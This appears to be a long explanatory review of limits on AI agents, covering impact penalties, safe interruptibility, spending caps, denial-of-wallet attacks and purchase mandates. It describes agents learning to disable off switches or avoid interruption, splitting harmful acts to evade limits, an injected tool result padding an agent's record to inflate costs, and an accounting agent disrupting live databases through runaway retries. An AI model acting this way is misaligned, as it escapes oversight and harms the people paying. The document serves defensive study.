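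To calculate R, the AI compares the world in which it is on with one in which nobody managed to switch it on. It compares them using a very large number of unrelated readings, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of readings. Armstrong and Levinstein thought a very intelligent AI would require millions or billions of readings. They hoped that it could not gain much power without affecting some of them.

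Only predictable effects count toward the penalty. If the AI makes breakfast for an undecided voter who then swings a close election, the penalty is small because the AI could not have foreseen the result. That seems fair, but it also shows that the AI itself estimates R, whereas a fuse responds to the current without relying on the toaster to measure it.

### Counting lost options

Later proposals measured what an agent could still do after an action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, score how easily an agent can get from one state of the world to another. If the trip takes k steps, the score is γ^k, where γ is a number such as 0.99, and it is 0 if the trip is impossible. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state b is then the average loss of reachability over all states x:

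d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states and R(b, x) is the score for getting from b to x. Averaging over all states matters because a simpler rule, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. Either push was irreversible, but only one left the box stuck in a corner. Agents with the simpler rule pushed it into the corner, and agents with relative reachability did not.

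Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of other goals besides its task and penalises any change in how well it could achieve them. In the averaged form that Turner used a year later, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

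R(s, a) is now the ordinary reward for the task, n is the number of other goals and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to score on goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The designer chooses the weight λ. The agent only has to remain about as able to pursue the other goals as before; it does not have to pursue them.

### A small example

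In a grid with two rows of three squares, an agent starts at the top left, its target is at the top right, and a vase stands between them. Reaching the target earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.05. Walking through the vase takes two moves and scores 0.90, while going around by the bottom row takes four and scores 0.80, so without a penalty the agent breaks the vase.

Now give the agent three other goals, each worth 0.99^k if it is k moves away and 0 if it has become impossible. The first move changes their values as follows:

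| Other goal | Do nothing | Step into the vase | Step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the bottom left square | 0.990 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Reach the bottom right square | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Stand below an unbroken vase | 0.980 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Average change from doing nothing | 0 | 0.333 | 0.010 |

The penalties for the whole trip total about 0.34 on the short route through the vase and 0.04 on the detour around it. With λ at 1, the short route scores 0.56 and the detour 0.76, so the agent goes around the vase. The agent still breaks the vase if λ is below about a third, and it stays where it is if λ is above about 20, because even the detour's weighted penalty then exceeds its reward.

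A large enough reward outweighs the penalty. If arriving within two moves earned an extra half point, the agent would break the vase even with λ at 1.

A fixed budget works more like a trip limit. A budget of 0.1 forbids the step into the vase, whatever reward it would earn, because that step has an impact of 0.333. But the harmless detour also uses 0.04 of the budget per crossing, so the agent could go to the target and back once, and on its third crossing it would have to stop halfway along the bottom row, even though it had broken nothing. An impact budget does not recover until somebody resets it, whereas a fuse wire cools down between loads, so years of normal current do not add up to a blown fuse.

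Turner had proposed a budget of this kind in an earlier online post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Its unit is the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and the designer allows the agent a certain number of units per period. The post points out that the agent must keep a running total. Otherwise it could press a harmful button forever, even if it never planned more than five presses at a time, because each new plan would start the count from zero. Knight Capital's router failed in much the same way once it had lost its count of shares. The designer must still choose how many units to allow, and nobody has tested how many the world can bear.

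### The choice of baseline

Each of these measures compares the world with some alternative, and a poor choice of alternative can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

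Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted solves that problem but creates another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as impact at every later step, and the agent put it back on the belt after collecting the reward. An AI that cured a patient might have the same reason to undo the cure.

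The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five small grids. The agent was supposed to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

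| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
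| Attainable utility, compared with doing nothing at each step | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The best version could look nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the grid. A version that learned only by trial and error failed the off-switch test. Relative reachability did badly partly because of its baseline, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the same design choices as their own method. The table is therefore better evidence about baselines than about whether to count states or goals.

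Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would allow an agent to disable its off switch. An agent that is about to be switched off will soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can do. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also keep an agent from making useful changes.

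Even the step-by-step baseline can fail. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment means a crash, and measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but then the designer has to define safe inaction separately for every task.

### SafeLife

The grids had only dozens of states. SafeLife, a harder test, has billions, and comparing every pair of a billion states would take 10¹⁸ comparisons. SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so one careless move can set off a long chain of changes. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but its reward ignores the green cells. The experimenters measure side effects by how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without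 the agent.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single other goal, which no human chose. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. The other goal was to make that number large. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

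| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These results are impressive for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. A simpler penalty on any change from the starting state protected the green cells as well or better when little else was moving, but the agent usually earned less. In the last task, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

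But the method reduced damage without capping it. The main comparison also tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. When Turner and colleagues varied the settings, side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, although one version still reduced them substantially when every level was new. When the penalty's weight was too large, the agent stopped moving, as in the small example. And because the agent has to learn the penalty's effects, it can still do serious damage during training.

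### Small steps and missing goals

An agent might try to evade a limit by dividing a harmful act into many small ones. A running total of absolute changes prevents the simplest version of this. If an act lowers the value of a goal from 0.98 to 0.68, the penalty is 0.30 whether it happens in one step or in ten steps of 0.03. If the penalty depended on the square of the change, as heat depends on the square of the current, the ten small steps would incur only a tenth of the penalty for the single step. *Towards a New Impact Measure* shows that dividing actions more finely can only raise the total. However, long, careful, harmless work also builds up a large penalty.

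Delayed effects are harder to detect. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables the switch, and its other goal earns a point for every step it stays on. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points, while waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1 point, although doing so changes the outcome by about 250. The planning agent avoided this error by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice, which requires a good model of the world.

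The result also depends on the set of goals. Without the third goal in the small example, stepping into the vase would incur no larger a penalty than an ordinary move. Averaging over many goals can also make the penalty for breaking the vase too small to change the agent's route. If only one goal in a hundred involved the vase and every move changed each of the others by about 0.01, the total penalty would be about 0.03 for the route through the vase and 0.04 for the route around it. No value of λ would then make the agent go around. It would break the vase or, with λ above about 30, stay where it was.

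Turner and colleagues reply that goals in realistic settings are connected, since broken equipment interferes with almost anything one might do in a factory. In their grids, as few as five random goals were enough. That is encouraging, but somebody has to check that the goals are connected in each environment. Deleting four hundred files may matter a great deal to their owner but hardly affect what the agent can do. *Be Considerate* (2021) discusses methods that take account of harm to other agents, which would help with this but require knowing what those agents want.

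### What became of impact measures

By 2023 nobody had turned these ideas into a general standard. *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), still called a formal definition of low impact elusive. A list on Turner's website, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, also mentions the extra computing and training time these measures would need, which companies under competitive pressure have a reason to avoid.

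Later researchers have mostly reused parts of the theory. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a version of Turner's penalty above the agent's task, so that no amount of success at the task can offset additional impact. This removes the problem of trading impact against task success, but strictly applied it also rules out a tiny increase in impact that would bring a huge benefit. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment to evaluate what agents can do rather than to restrain them.

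*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces the other goals with scores from several weaker overseers, such as smaller AI models. The program raises the penalty's weight, λ, after each violation and lowers it slightly after each safe action, so that violations settle near a rate the user has chosen. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets. This is a practical way to set λ if someone can recognise violations after they happen and occasional violations are tolerable.

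Researchers also still use reversibility as a separate idea. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) links relative reachability to whether a language-model agent knows the effects of its tools, and mentions guards that block tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Such a guard checks one action at a time, which is much easier than measuring total impact.

### Stopping a learner without teaching it to avoid the stop

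A good measure and a sensible threshold would not be enough if the agent learned to avoid being stopped. Traders who expect a halt may sell before it comes, and an agent can learn to do something similar from experience alone. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off and carries it back inside. Going out therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its owner would rather have it outside.

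Their numerical example shows how this depends on the learning method. In the first state, a learner can take a safe action that earns 0.9 and keeps it there, or another that earns 1 and moves it to a second state. There it can earn 1 again, unless an operator forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Repeating the safe action is therefore worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, or 1.8 in total. The alternative is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if the operator interrupts at least half the time. A learner that takes the interruptions into account will then choose the safe action and never enter the state where the operator can interrupt it.

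Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. They differ in what they use for the next step:

- **Q-learning:** reward + γ × the value of the best action available next
- **Sarsa:** reward + γ × the value of the action the learner actually takes next

Suppose that in the second state the learner's own choice is worth 2 and the forced action is worth 1. Q-learning values the better course at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, however often the operator intervenes, because the best available action stays the same. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken. If the operator intervenes half the time, Sarsa values that course at 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is less than 1.8, so it learns to avoid the second state.

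Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run interruptions do not bias what it learns to do. Sarsa is not, but it becomes safely interruptible with a small change: after an interruption, it updates its estimate using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies the same question for several learners that train together.

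One condition of the proof that matters for a trip limit is that the learner must be able to get from any state to any other, which it cannot do after permanently deleting a file. Orseau and Armstrong also have a weaker result for worlds where mistakes can be permanent, but it applies to an idealised agent that no computer could run.

Second, the stop must sometimes fail during training, or the learner might never find out what lies beyond the point where people interrupt it. The probability that the stop works must rise slowly towards 1. On one schedule that the proof allows, this probability is 1 − 1/log t after t steps, so the stop would still fail about one time in 14 after a million steps. Other permitted schedules do better, but deliberately ignoring some faults would be unacceptable in an electrical breaker.

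Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. They also did not solve the case where the agent knows about a stop in advance, such as one at two o'clock every night. A learner that ignores interruptions will not resist such a stop, but it also will not finish or put away its work beforehand.

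## Spending caps on AI agents, 2023 to 2026

An agent's spending is much easier to measure than its impact. Since providers charge by the token, a program can add up an agent's running costs as it works and stop it at a preset total. Developers have still received unexpected bills. Some had set no cap, while others had capped the wrong quantity or had a cap that acted too late.

### How overruns happen

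*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed overruns from 21 open-source projects for building agents. Khan, an independent researcher, selected popular GitHub projects that offered some kind of budget setting or had a fault report about runaway costs. Khan then searched their fault reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates found. In 63 of these, a user described an actual overrun. In another 28, the project's developers acknowledged that a spending control was missing or broken. Fourteen requested such a control, and five were borderline.

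A second person then labelled the reports without seeing the first set of labels. The two agreed on the type of report in 101 of 113 ratings, which is good agreement even after allowing for chance. They agreed much less often about the cause, so the counts in this table are approximate:

| Main cause | Entries, of 110 |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that the software hid or misreported | 22 |
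| A record that kept growing | 13 |
| Stored data that inflated the cost | 13 |
| No budget control at all | 12 |
| Several agents spending from one budget | 11 |
| Settings lost on the way to the provider | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

In a retry loop, an agent repeats a failed call, at a few cents per attempt, until somebody notices. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lost $235 in four days to a loop in the step that shortens the agent's record. As the record grows, a single call can also become expensive. In one project, the component that monitored the agent sent up to 2 million tokens in one request.

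One person reported the largest loss, about $2,150, which makes up most of the catalogue's dollar total. Developers often fixed these faults within a day or two. Khan found no case in which developers had prevented an overrun before any user paid for it, though a catalogue of overruns would be unlikely to include one.

The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are, because Khan looked for them in projects that already showed signs of the problem. Khan partly addressed this with a second sample of 20 projects, chosen by popularity alone, and found likely cases in 12. But only one person judged them, often from a title and a first comment. Neither sample includes commercial products whose fault reports are private, or shows how many agents ran without trouble.

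### Fifty thousand dollars in an hour

A much larger overrun happened at an unnamed financial company. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which is the source for Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) gives a more detailed but second-hand account. Churchill's firm runs agents of its own.

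The company was using an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. Although nobody had attacked it, the agent then tried repeatedly to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour.

On these figures, the calls cost about $3.30 each and the bill grew by about $14 a second. A $100 cap would have stopped the agent after roughly seven seconds. With only an e-mail alert that somebody read ten minutes later, the agent would have spent more than $8,000 in the meantime. The agent made at least four calls a second, and a model usually takes several seconds to answer a long request, so many of the calls probably ran at the same time. That overlap would have made some kinds of cap less accurate.

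The agent could also write to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions. A spending cap would have ended the disruption sooner, but the agent could have made its first bad change to a database before it had spent more than a few cents.

### Checking after the call or before it

The simplest spending cap is a post-call check. When a reply arrives, the program adds its cost to a running total, and it sends the next request only if that total is below the cap.

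Suppose the cap is $10, the agent has spent $9.90 and each call costs $0.40. The total is below the cap, so the program sends the request, which brings the total to $10.30. The extra 30 cents is the let-through, and for one agent making one call at a time it is always less than the cost of a call.

Simultaneous calls make it larger. If eight sub-agents check the total at the same moment, each of them finds $9.90 and sends its request. Together they spend $3.20, and the total reaches $13.10. In general, if at most k calls are under way at once and none costs more than m dollars, a post-call check with a cap of B dollars keeps spending below

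B + km

The let-through may be acceptable when calls cost a fraction of a cent. With a hundred calls at once and $3.30 a call, as in the accounting case, it could reach $330.

A reservation prevents the overshoot by counting the cost before the program sends anything:

1. The program estimates the most that the call could cost.
2. It adds this estimate to the money already spent and the money set aside for other calls. If the sum is more than the cap, it refuses the call.
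3. Otherwise it sets the estimate aside and sends the request.
4. When the reply arrives, it records the actual cost and releases the rest.

If the program reserves $0.80 for each call, it refuses the next call when spending is at $9.90, because the total could reach $10.70. It refuses all eight simultaneous calls for the same reason. Spending cannot exceed the cap as long as each call costs no more than its reservation and the money spent plus the money reserved never exceeds the cap.

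The disadvantage is that some money stays unused. An agent that starts from zero and makes $0.40 calls one at a time will stop at $9.60, although one more call would have brought it to exactly $10. Reservations can also cause false trips when plenty of money is left. If eight sub-agents each request a call when the total is $5, the program has room for six reservations of $0.80 and refuses the other two, though all eight calls would have cost only $3.20. The two can try again once the first replies arrive and the program releases the unspent money.

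### Testing the caps

Khan compared both methods on a task based on a retry loop from the catalogue. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with a spending cap of two cents. Five common controls let the agent exceed the cap in all 30 of their runs, while a program that used reservations kept it within the cap in all 30.

Three of the five controls limited the number of steps, to 20, five and four respectively, rather than the money spent. Khan included them because developers often rely on them to limit costs. In a related test with a cap of about half a cent, spending under such limits reached as much as 1,395 percent of the cap. The step counters worked as intended, but one model wrote much longer replies than the others, so its steps cost more.

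The other two controls measured money and checked it after each call. On a task that keeps going until something stops it, spending will almost always overshoot a cap checked this way, so 30 out of 30 is unsurprising. That count does not measure the size of the excess, which could be a serious sum or a fraction of a cent.

The 30 runs were also nearly identical, because Khan had turned off the random variation in the model's replies. A better test of the reservations used 160 runs at several levels of variation and produced no overshoots or false refusals.

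When a single agent made the calls, a four-line Python counter did as well as Khan's much longer program. It used the same estimates and also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. For one agent, the important steps are making a good estimate and checking it before the call.

### Several agents with one budget

Eleven entries in the catalogue involve several agents sharing a budget. Khan reproduced this fault with three sub-agents that started at the same time. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, but the program estimated it at 31.

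In the faulty version, each sub-agent checked the shared total, waited for the model's reply and only then recorded the cost. All three therefore saw an untouched budget. The corrected versions either put a lock on the total, so that only one sub-agent at a time could check it and make a reservation, or split the budget into three parts beforehand. The table gives the amounts in thousandths of a cent:

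| Method | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Overshoots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared total, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared total, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split in three | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split in three | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The unlocked version was wrong every time, though each line of its code looks sensible on its own. The fault appears only when the three calls together cost more than the budget, so a developer who tests with a generous budget will not see it.

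The safe versions stayed within budget but did less work than it allowed. A budget of 60 had room for two calls, but the locked version allowed only one, because the first reservation of 31 left only 29. A second call could have run if it had waited for the first to finish and release its unspent 8. Splitting the budget allowed no calls at all, because each sub-agent got 20 and needed to reserve 31.

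Khan wrote the split version in Rust, a language whose compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) can require each value to have only one owner. Each budget is such a value, so the compiler rejects code that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it to a sub-agent. The locked Python version also never overshot, so Rust's advantage is that it catches a programmer's mistake before the agent runs. Most of the projects in the catalogue use Python, which has no such check.

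### What a reservation costs

The reserved amount has to cover the worst case, and Khan's default method set aside about four to six times what calls actually cost. The method counts the bytes in the request instead of its tokens, which tends to give a high estimate because a token usually contains several bytes. For Anthropic's models, the program also doubled the estimate. The doubling left little margin in one case, where complicated tool descriptions made the undoubled estimate too low by a factor of 1.88.

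More accurate estimates are possible. One version adjusted its estimates as it went and typically reserved 2.1 times the actual cost. Another got an exact token count before each call and reserved almost exactly the right amount, but this added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call. An agent that makes 100 calls would take about 1.5 to 3 minutes longer.

In a trial with Rig, a framework for building agents in Rust, a high cost estimate left part of a small budget unused. The agent had 40 tasks and a cap of five cents. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, an average of about 0.18 cents each. The program refused the other 18 because it reserved 5.64 times the average, or about 1.04 cents, for the next task, and only 0.96 cents remained. At the average cost, that would have covered about five more tasks.

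The loss matters less with a larger cap. When calls run one at a time, the money left over is less than one reservation, so the same agent with a $50 cap would also have stopped about a cent short. High estimates are a bigger problem when many calls run at once or the developer must pay in advance. In Khan's example, 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 would cost $500 but tie up $3,000.

### Tokens that the estimate leaves out

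Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for this text even when the user never sees it. According to Khan, the usual setting for the maximum length of a reply does not limit these reasoning tokens, so the program cannot calculate the most a call might cost. Suppose output costs $10 per million tokens and the program reserves one cent for a reply of up to 1,000 tokens. If the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token reply, the output costs 21 cents.

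This breaks the guarantee, because a call can now cost more than its reservation. Early estimates for such models were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own limits on reasoning and using reservations as a second layer. That is sensible, but it means the method is weakest for the models people tend to choose for long and difficult work.

The guarantee also depends on the provider reporting usage honestly and completely. The program calculates the actual cost of a call from these reports, and if somebody cancels a reply halfway, the final figure may never arrive. A developer can avoid this problem by never releasing unspent money, but the agent then gets much less work out of its budget. A price rise in the middle of a session would also make every reservation too low.

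### Attacks that run up the bill

The overruns described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also cause one deliberately, which security researchers call a denial-of-wallet attack. In *Persistent Billable State* (September 2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues studied an attacker who controls the results that one of the agent's tools returns, for example by taking over a document service. The attacker cannot change the user's request or the agent's settings and does not have the victim's password.

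The attack exploits the growth of the agent's record. The attacker pads the tool's results so that each pass adds more text, and includes a request to fetch the next page so that the agent makes more passes. If the first request has 200 tokens and each pass adds 10,000, the agent sends about 2.8 million tokens over 24 passes, nearly 14,000 times as many as in the first request.

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions with six families of models. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the size of the first request. This ratio makes the attack seem more expensive than it was, partly because first requests can be very short. At list prices, the most expensive attack cost $3.40, about 136 times the $0.025 cost of the most expensive harmless session. An attacker could repeat it every time somebody used the tool.

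In the same study, keeping the whole record raised the average cost of a session by 21 to 36 percent, after allowing for providers' discounts on repeated text. Deleting old tool results saved money, but the agents then finished only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When a program instead shortened the results by fixed rules, the agents finished 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with another. Shortening the results is therefore a much better choice, although 12 tasks is a small sample.

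A spending cap alone is an imperfect defence against this attack. Of the 69 attack sessions with a known cost, 51 cost more than $0.10, which is four times the cost of the most expensive harmless session. A cap at that level would have missed the other 18. A cap also gives the attacker a second way to do harm, because using up the budget stops the user's task.

Zhang and colleagues therefore combined a cap on total spending with limits on the size of each request, its growth from one call to the next, and the number of further calls a tool result can trigger. Their program applies all four limits before a tool's result goes back to the model. It stopped all 41 recorded attacks they tested it on, at each of three settings. In a live test, it blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 harmless tasks finish.

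These results are encouraging, but the harmless tasks had only four steps each, so they provide little evidence about false trips in long jobs. The attacks were recorded, so they could not adapt to the limits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could stay under fixed limits by spreading the growth over many calls.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 95 public code repositories for tool servers and related software, drawn at random from 3,830. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard, and only one limited cost. Agents that use the other 94 may still have spending caps. The natural place for a cap is the program that runs the agent, as the researchers argue, and a tool server usually has no access to the agent's total bill.

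### Budgets that retries cannot renew

A cap on each attempt is of little use if a failed task restarts with a new budget. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this. A trusted program divides the job into subtasks before the agent starts and gives each one a single allowance of tokens, based on how many similar work normally needs. The agent can change its plan within a subtask but cannot create new subtasks with their own budgets.

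All calls pass through a gateway, which calculates the most tokens a call could use and reserves them before sending the request. When the reply arrives, the gateway records the actual use and releases the remainder. The program also checks for itself whether a subtask is complete, for example by looking up an order in the company's database, so an agent cannot unlock the next allowance just by reporting success.

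If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, it may draw on a recovery pool that the whole job shares and that is never refilled. Suppose a job has ten subtasks with 50,000 tokens each and a pool of 100,000. The job can use at most 600,000 tokens, however many times a malicious tool returns an error. If every retry got a new allowance instead, 20 retries of one subtask could use a million tokens.

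*Bounded Autonomy* reports that its system kept total token use within bounds in tests with both attacks and ordinary work, and that ordinary tasks still succeeded. This bound assumes that no call uses more tokens than the gateway has calculated. The design treats any exception as an infrastructure failure outside its scope, so the provider would have to enforce a limit on hidden reasoning tokens. The design also needs a list of subtasks in advance and a reliable way to check each one, so it suits refund processing much better than open-ended research.

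### Why some caps belong with the provider

A spending cap in the developer's own program counts only the calls that pass through that program. If a thief copies the key that identifies the developer to the provider, the thief's requests go straight to the provider and the cap doesn't count them. Similarly, a fuse doesn't limit current drawn from the supply cable on the street side of the fuse box.

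Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes an underground market in stolen access to models, with losses to victims in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports from the same investigation that fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) cites a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

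A provider's cap can cover these requests because the provider handles all of them, but the provider has to count them quickly. InfoQ (2026) discusses a theft that cost one customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS) $14,000. AWS logs each call to a model within minutes, but the cost may take a day to appear in the billing data. Customers could set access to be cut off automatically when spending passed a budget, but AWS checked the budget only at intervals, so a thief might have hours to spend money before the cutoff. A practitioner in the discussion thought the whole $14,000 could have been spent during this delay.

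Khan recommends the same AWS budget actions to customers who use models only through AWS, because faulty code on the customer's side cannot bypass them. That advantage does not make up for a delay of hours. A faster method would count calls or tokens as they happen and multiply by the price, instead of waiting for the official bill.

Morales, a writer for the technology site Tom's Hardware, reports a similar problem at Google Cloud, where a customer had a budget of $7 and a spending cap of $1,400. An attacker found a forgotten public key and used it to send 60,000 requests, and the bill came to about $18,000, more than ten times the cap.

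### Alerts and hard stops

Cloud companies long offered budgets that only sent an e-mail. Unlike a trip limit, an e-mail stops nothing until a person reads it and acts. In 2026, two of the largest companies added automatic stops. According to *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (Willison, 2026), Google Cloud introduced monthly caps on particular services within a project in July. AWS announced spending limits on 16 September, initially for a small number of customers. If a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it for the rest of the month.

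The companies that make the models also limit spending. In 2025 Anthropic set a monthly spending limit for each organisation that used its models through its programming interface, and refused further requests once the organisation reached it. OpenAI sold many customers prepaid credit, which also works as a cap. It warned them that it might be slow to cut off access when the credit ran out, so the balance could fall below zero, as it can with any check made after a call. Both companies also let customers limit the length of a single reply. That setting helps a program calculate how much to reserve for a call, but it does not limit total spending, since the agent can make another call.

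Willison wants hard caps to be the default on every service that charges by use. Agents make it very easy for people, often those with little experience of running software, to start something that costs money. A warning that arrives at midnight doesn't help somebody who is asleep. He would still let customers remove the cap by ticking a clearly worded box to accept responsibility for the charges.

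The usual objection to a cap is that it can take a working business offline. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would rather see errors than a surprise bill of more than $10,000. This is probably true of people with hobby projects, who lose almost nothing in an outage. It is less obviously true of an online shop that earns $2,000 an hour in profit, which would lose $10,000 in a five-hour outage, perhaps on its busiest day of the year. But such a shop can be expected to read about the setting and choose deliberately. A default matters most to people who never look at the setting, and for them a hard cap seems safer.

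Much of the objection also depends on how much the cap turns off. A limit that pauses a whole project stops the shop's website along with a runaway agent. Google's version can apply to a single service, so a customer could cap the use of AI models and leave the website running. Caps can also be coordinated as fuses are. An agent might have a cap of $10 a task, the model service $500 a month and the whole project $5,000, so that an agent stuck in an ordinary loop trips only its own cap.

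The length of the period matters too. A limit of $3,000 a month allows about $100 a day, but a fast loop could use all of it on the first morning. The project would then be down for four weeks, unless somebody raised the limit. Adding a daily cap of $200 would leave most of the money for later in the month and cause few false trips, as long as normal use does not vary too much from day to day.

### Limits on what an agent buys

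An agent that shops for its user needs a separate limit on purchases. This limit is easier to calculate because sellers normally state the price before the sale. If a flight is listed at $380, the program can check that amount against the limit and refuse the purchase if it would exceed it, without setting aside several times the price.

Two sets of technical rules for purchases by AI agents appeared in September 2025. One of them, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A user who is present approves the exact items and price in a "cart mandate". For a purchase that the agent will make later, the user signs an "intent mandate" with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The seller and the payment companies can check the signature, so they do not have to rely on the agent's account of what the user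 wanted.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, puts the spending limit in a payment token that stands in for the card number. The agent's side passes on this token, which is valid for one purchase from one seller and carries a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time. If the agent makes a mistake or somebody steals the token, the seller's payment company should refuse any charge above the maximum. The limit therefore works outside the agent, as a fuse works outside the toaster.

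A maximum for each purchase does not limit the number of purchases. An agent that can get a new $50 authorisation whenever it asks could spend $1,000 in 20 orders. Somebody also has to keep a running total, and if several agents share the money, checking the total and reserving the funds have to happen in one step. A prepaid wallet is a simple way to cap total spending. Khan mentions ATXP, a payment service that refuses an agent's further paid requests once its wallet is empty.

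These limits also depend on what the user put into the mandate. If the mandate sets a maximum of $400 but no travel date, an agent could buy a $380 ticket for the wrong day without breaking any rule. Adding conditions prevents more of these mistakes, but the agent will more often find nothing it is allowed to buy.

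## Limits on how often and how widely an agent acts, 2025 and 2026

Deleting a database can cost an agent about as much as listing its tables, so a spending cap does little to prevent the deletion. Developers therefore also limit how many actions an agent takes, how long it runs and what it can reach.

### Steps, calls and minutes

The simplest of these caps counts passes through the agent's loop and ends the run after, say, 50. One pass may contain several tool calls, so some programs count the calls as well. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, a page of advice for customers who build agents, recommends capping both. It notes that a tool call costs money both for the tool and for the tokens the model needs to read the result.

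A cap on repeated calls is more selective. The program stops the agent after, for example, four identical calls in a row, with the same arguments each time. This would probably have stopped the accounting agent that made more than 15,000 calls over one corrupted value, unless it changed the wording of each attempt. The cap can also cause false trips. An agent waiting for a slow job has good reason to check the job's status every minute, so the developer has to exempt such calls.

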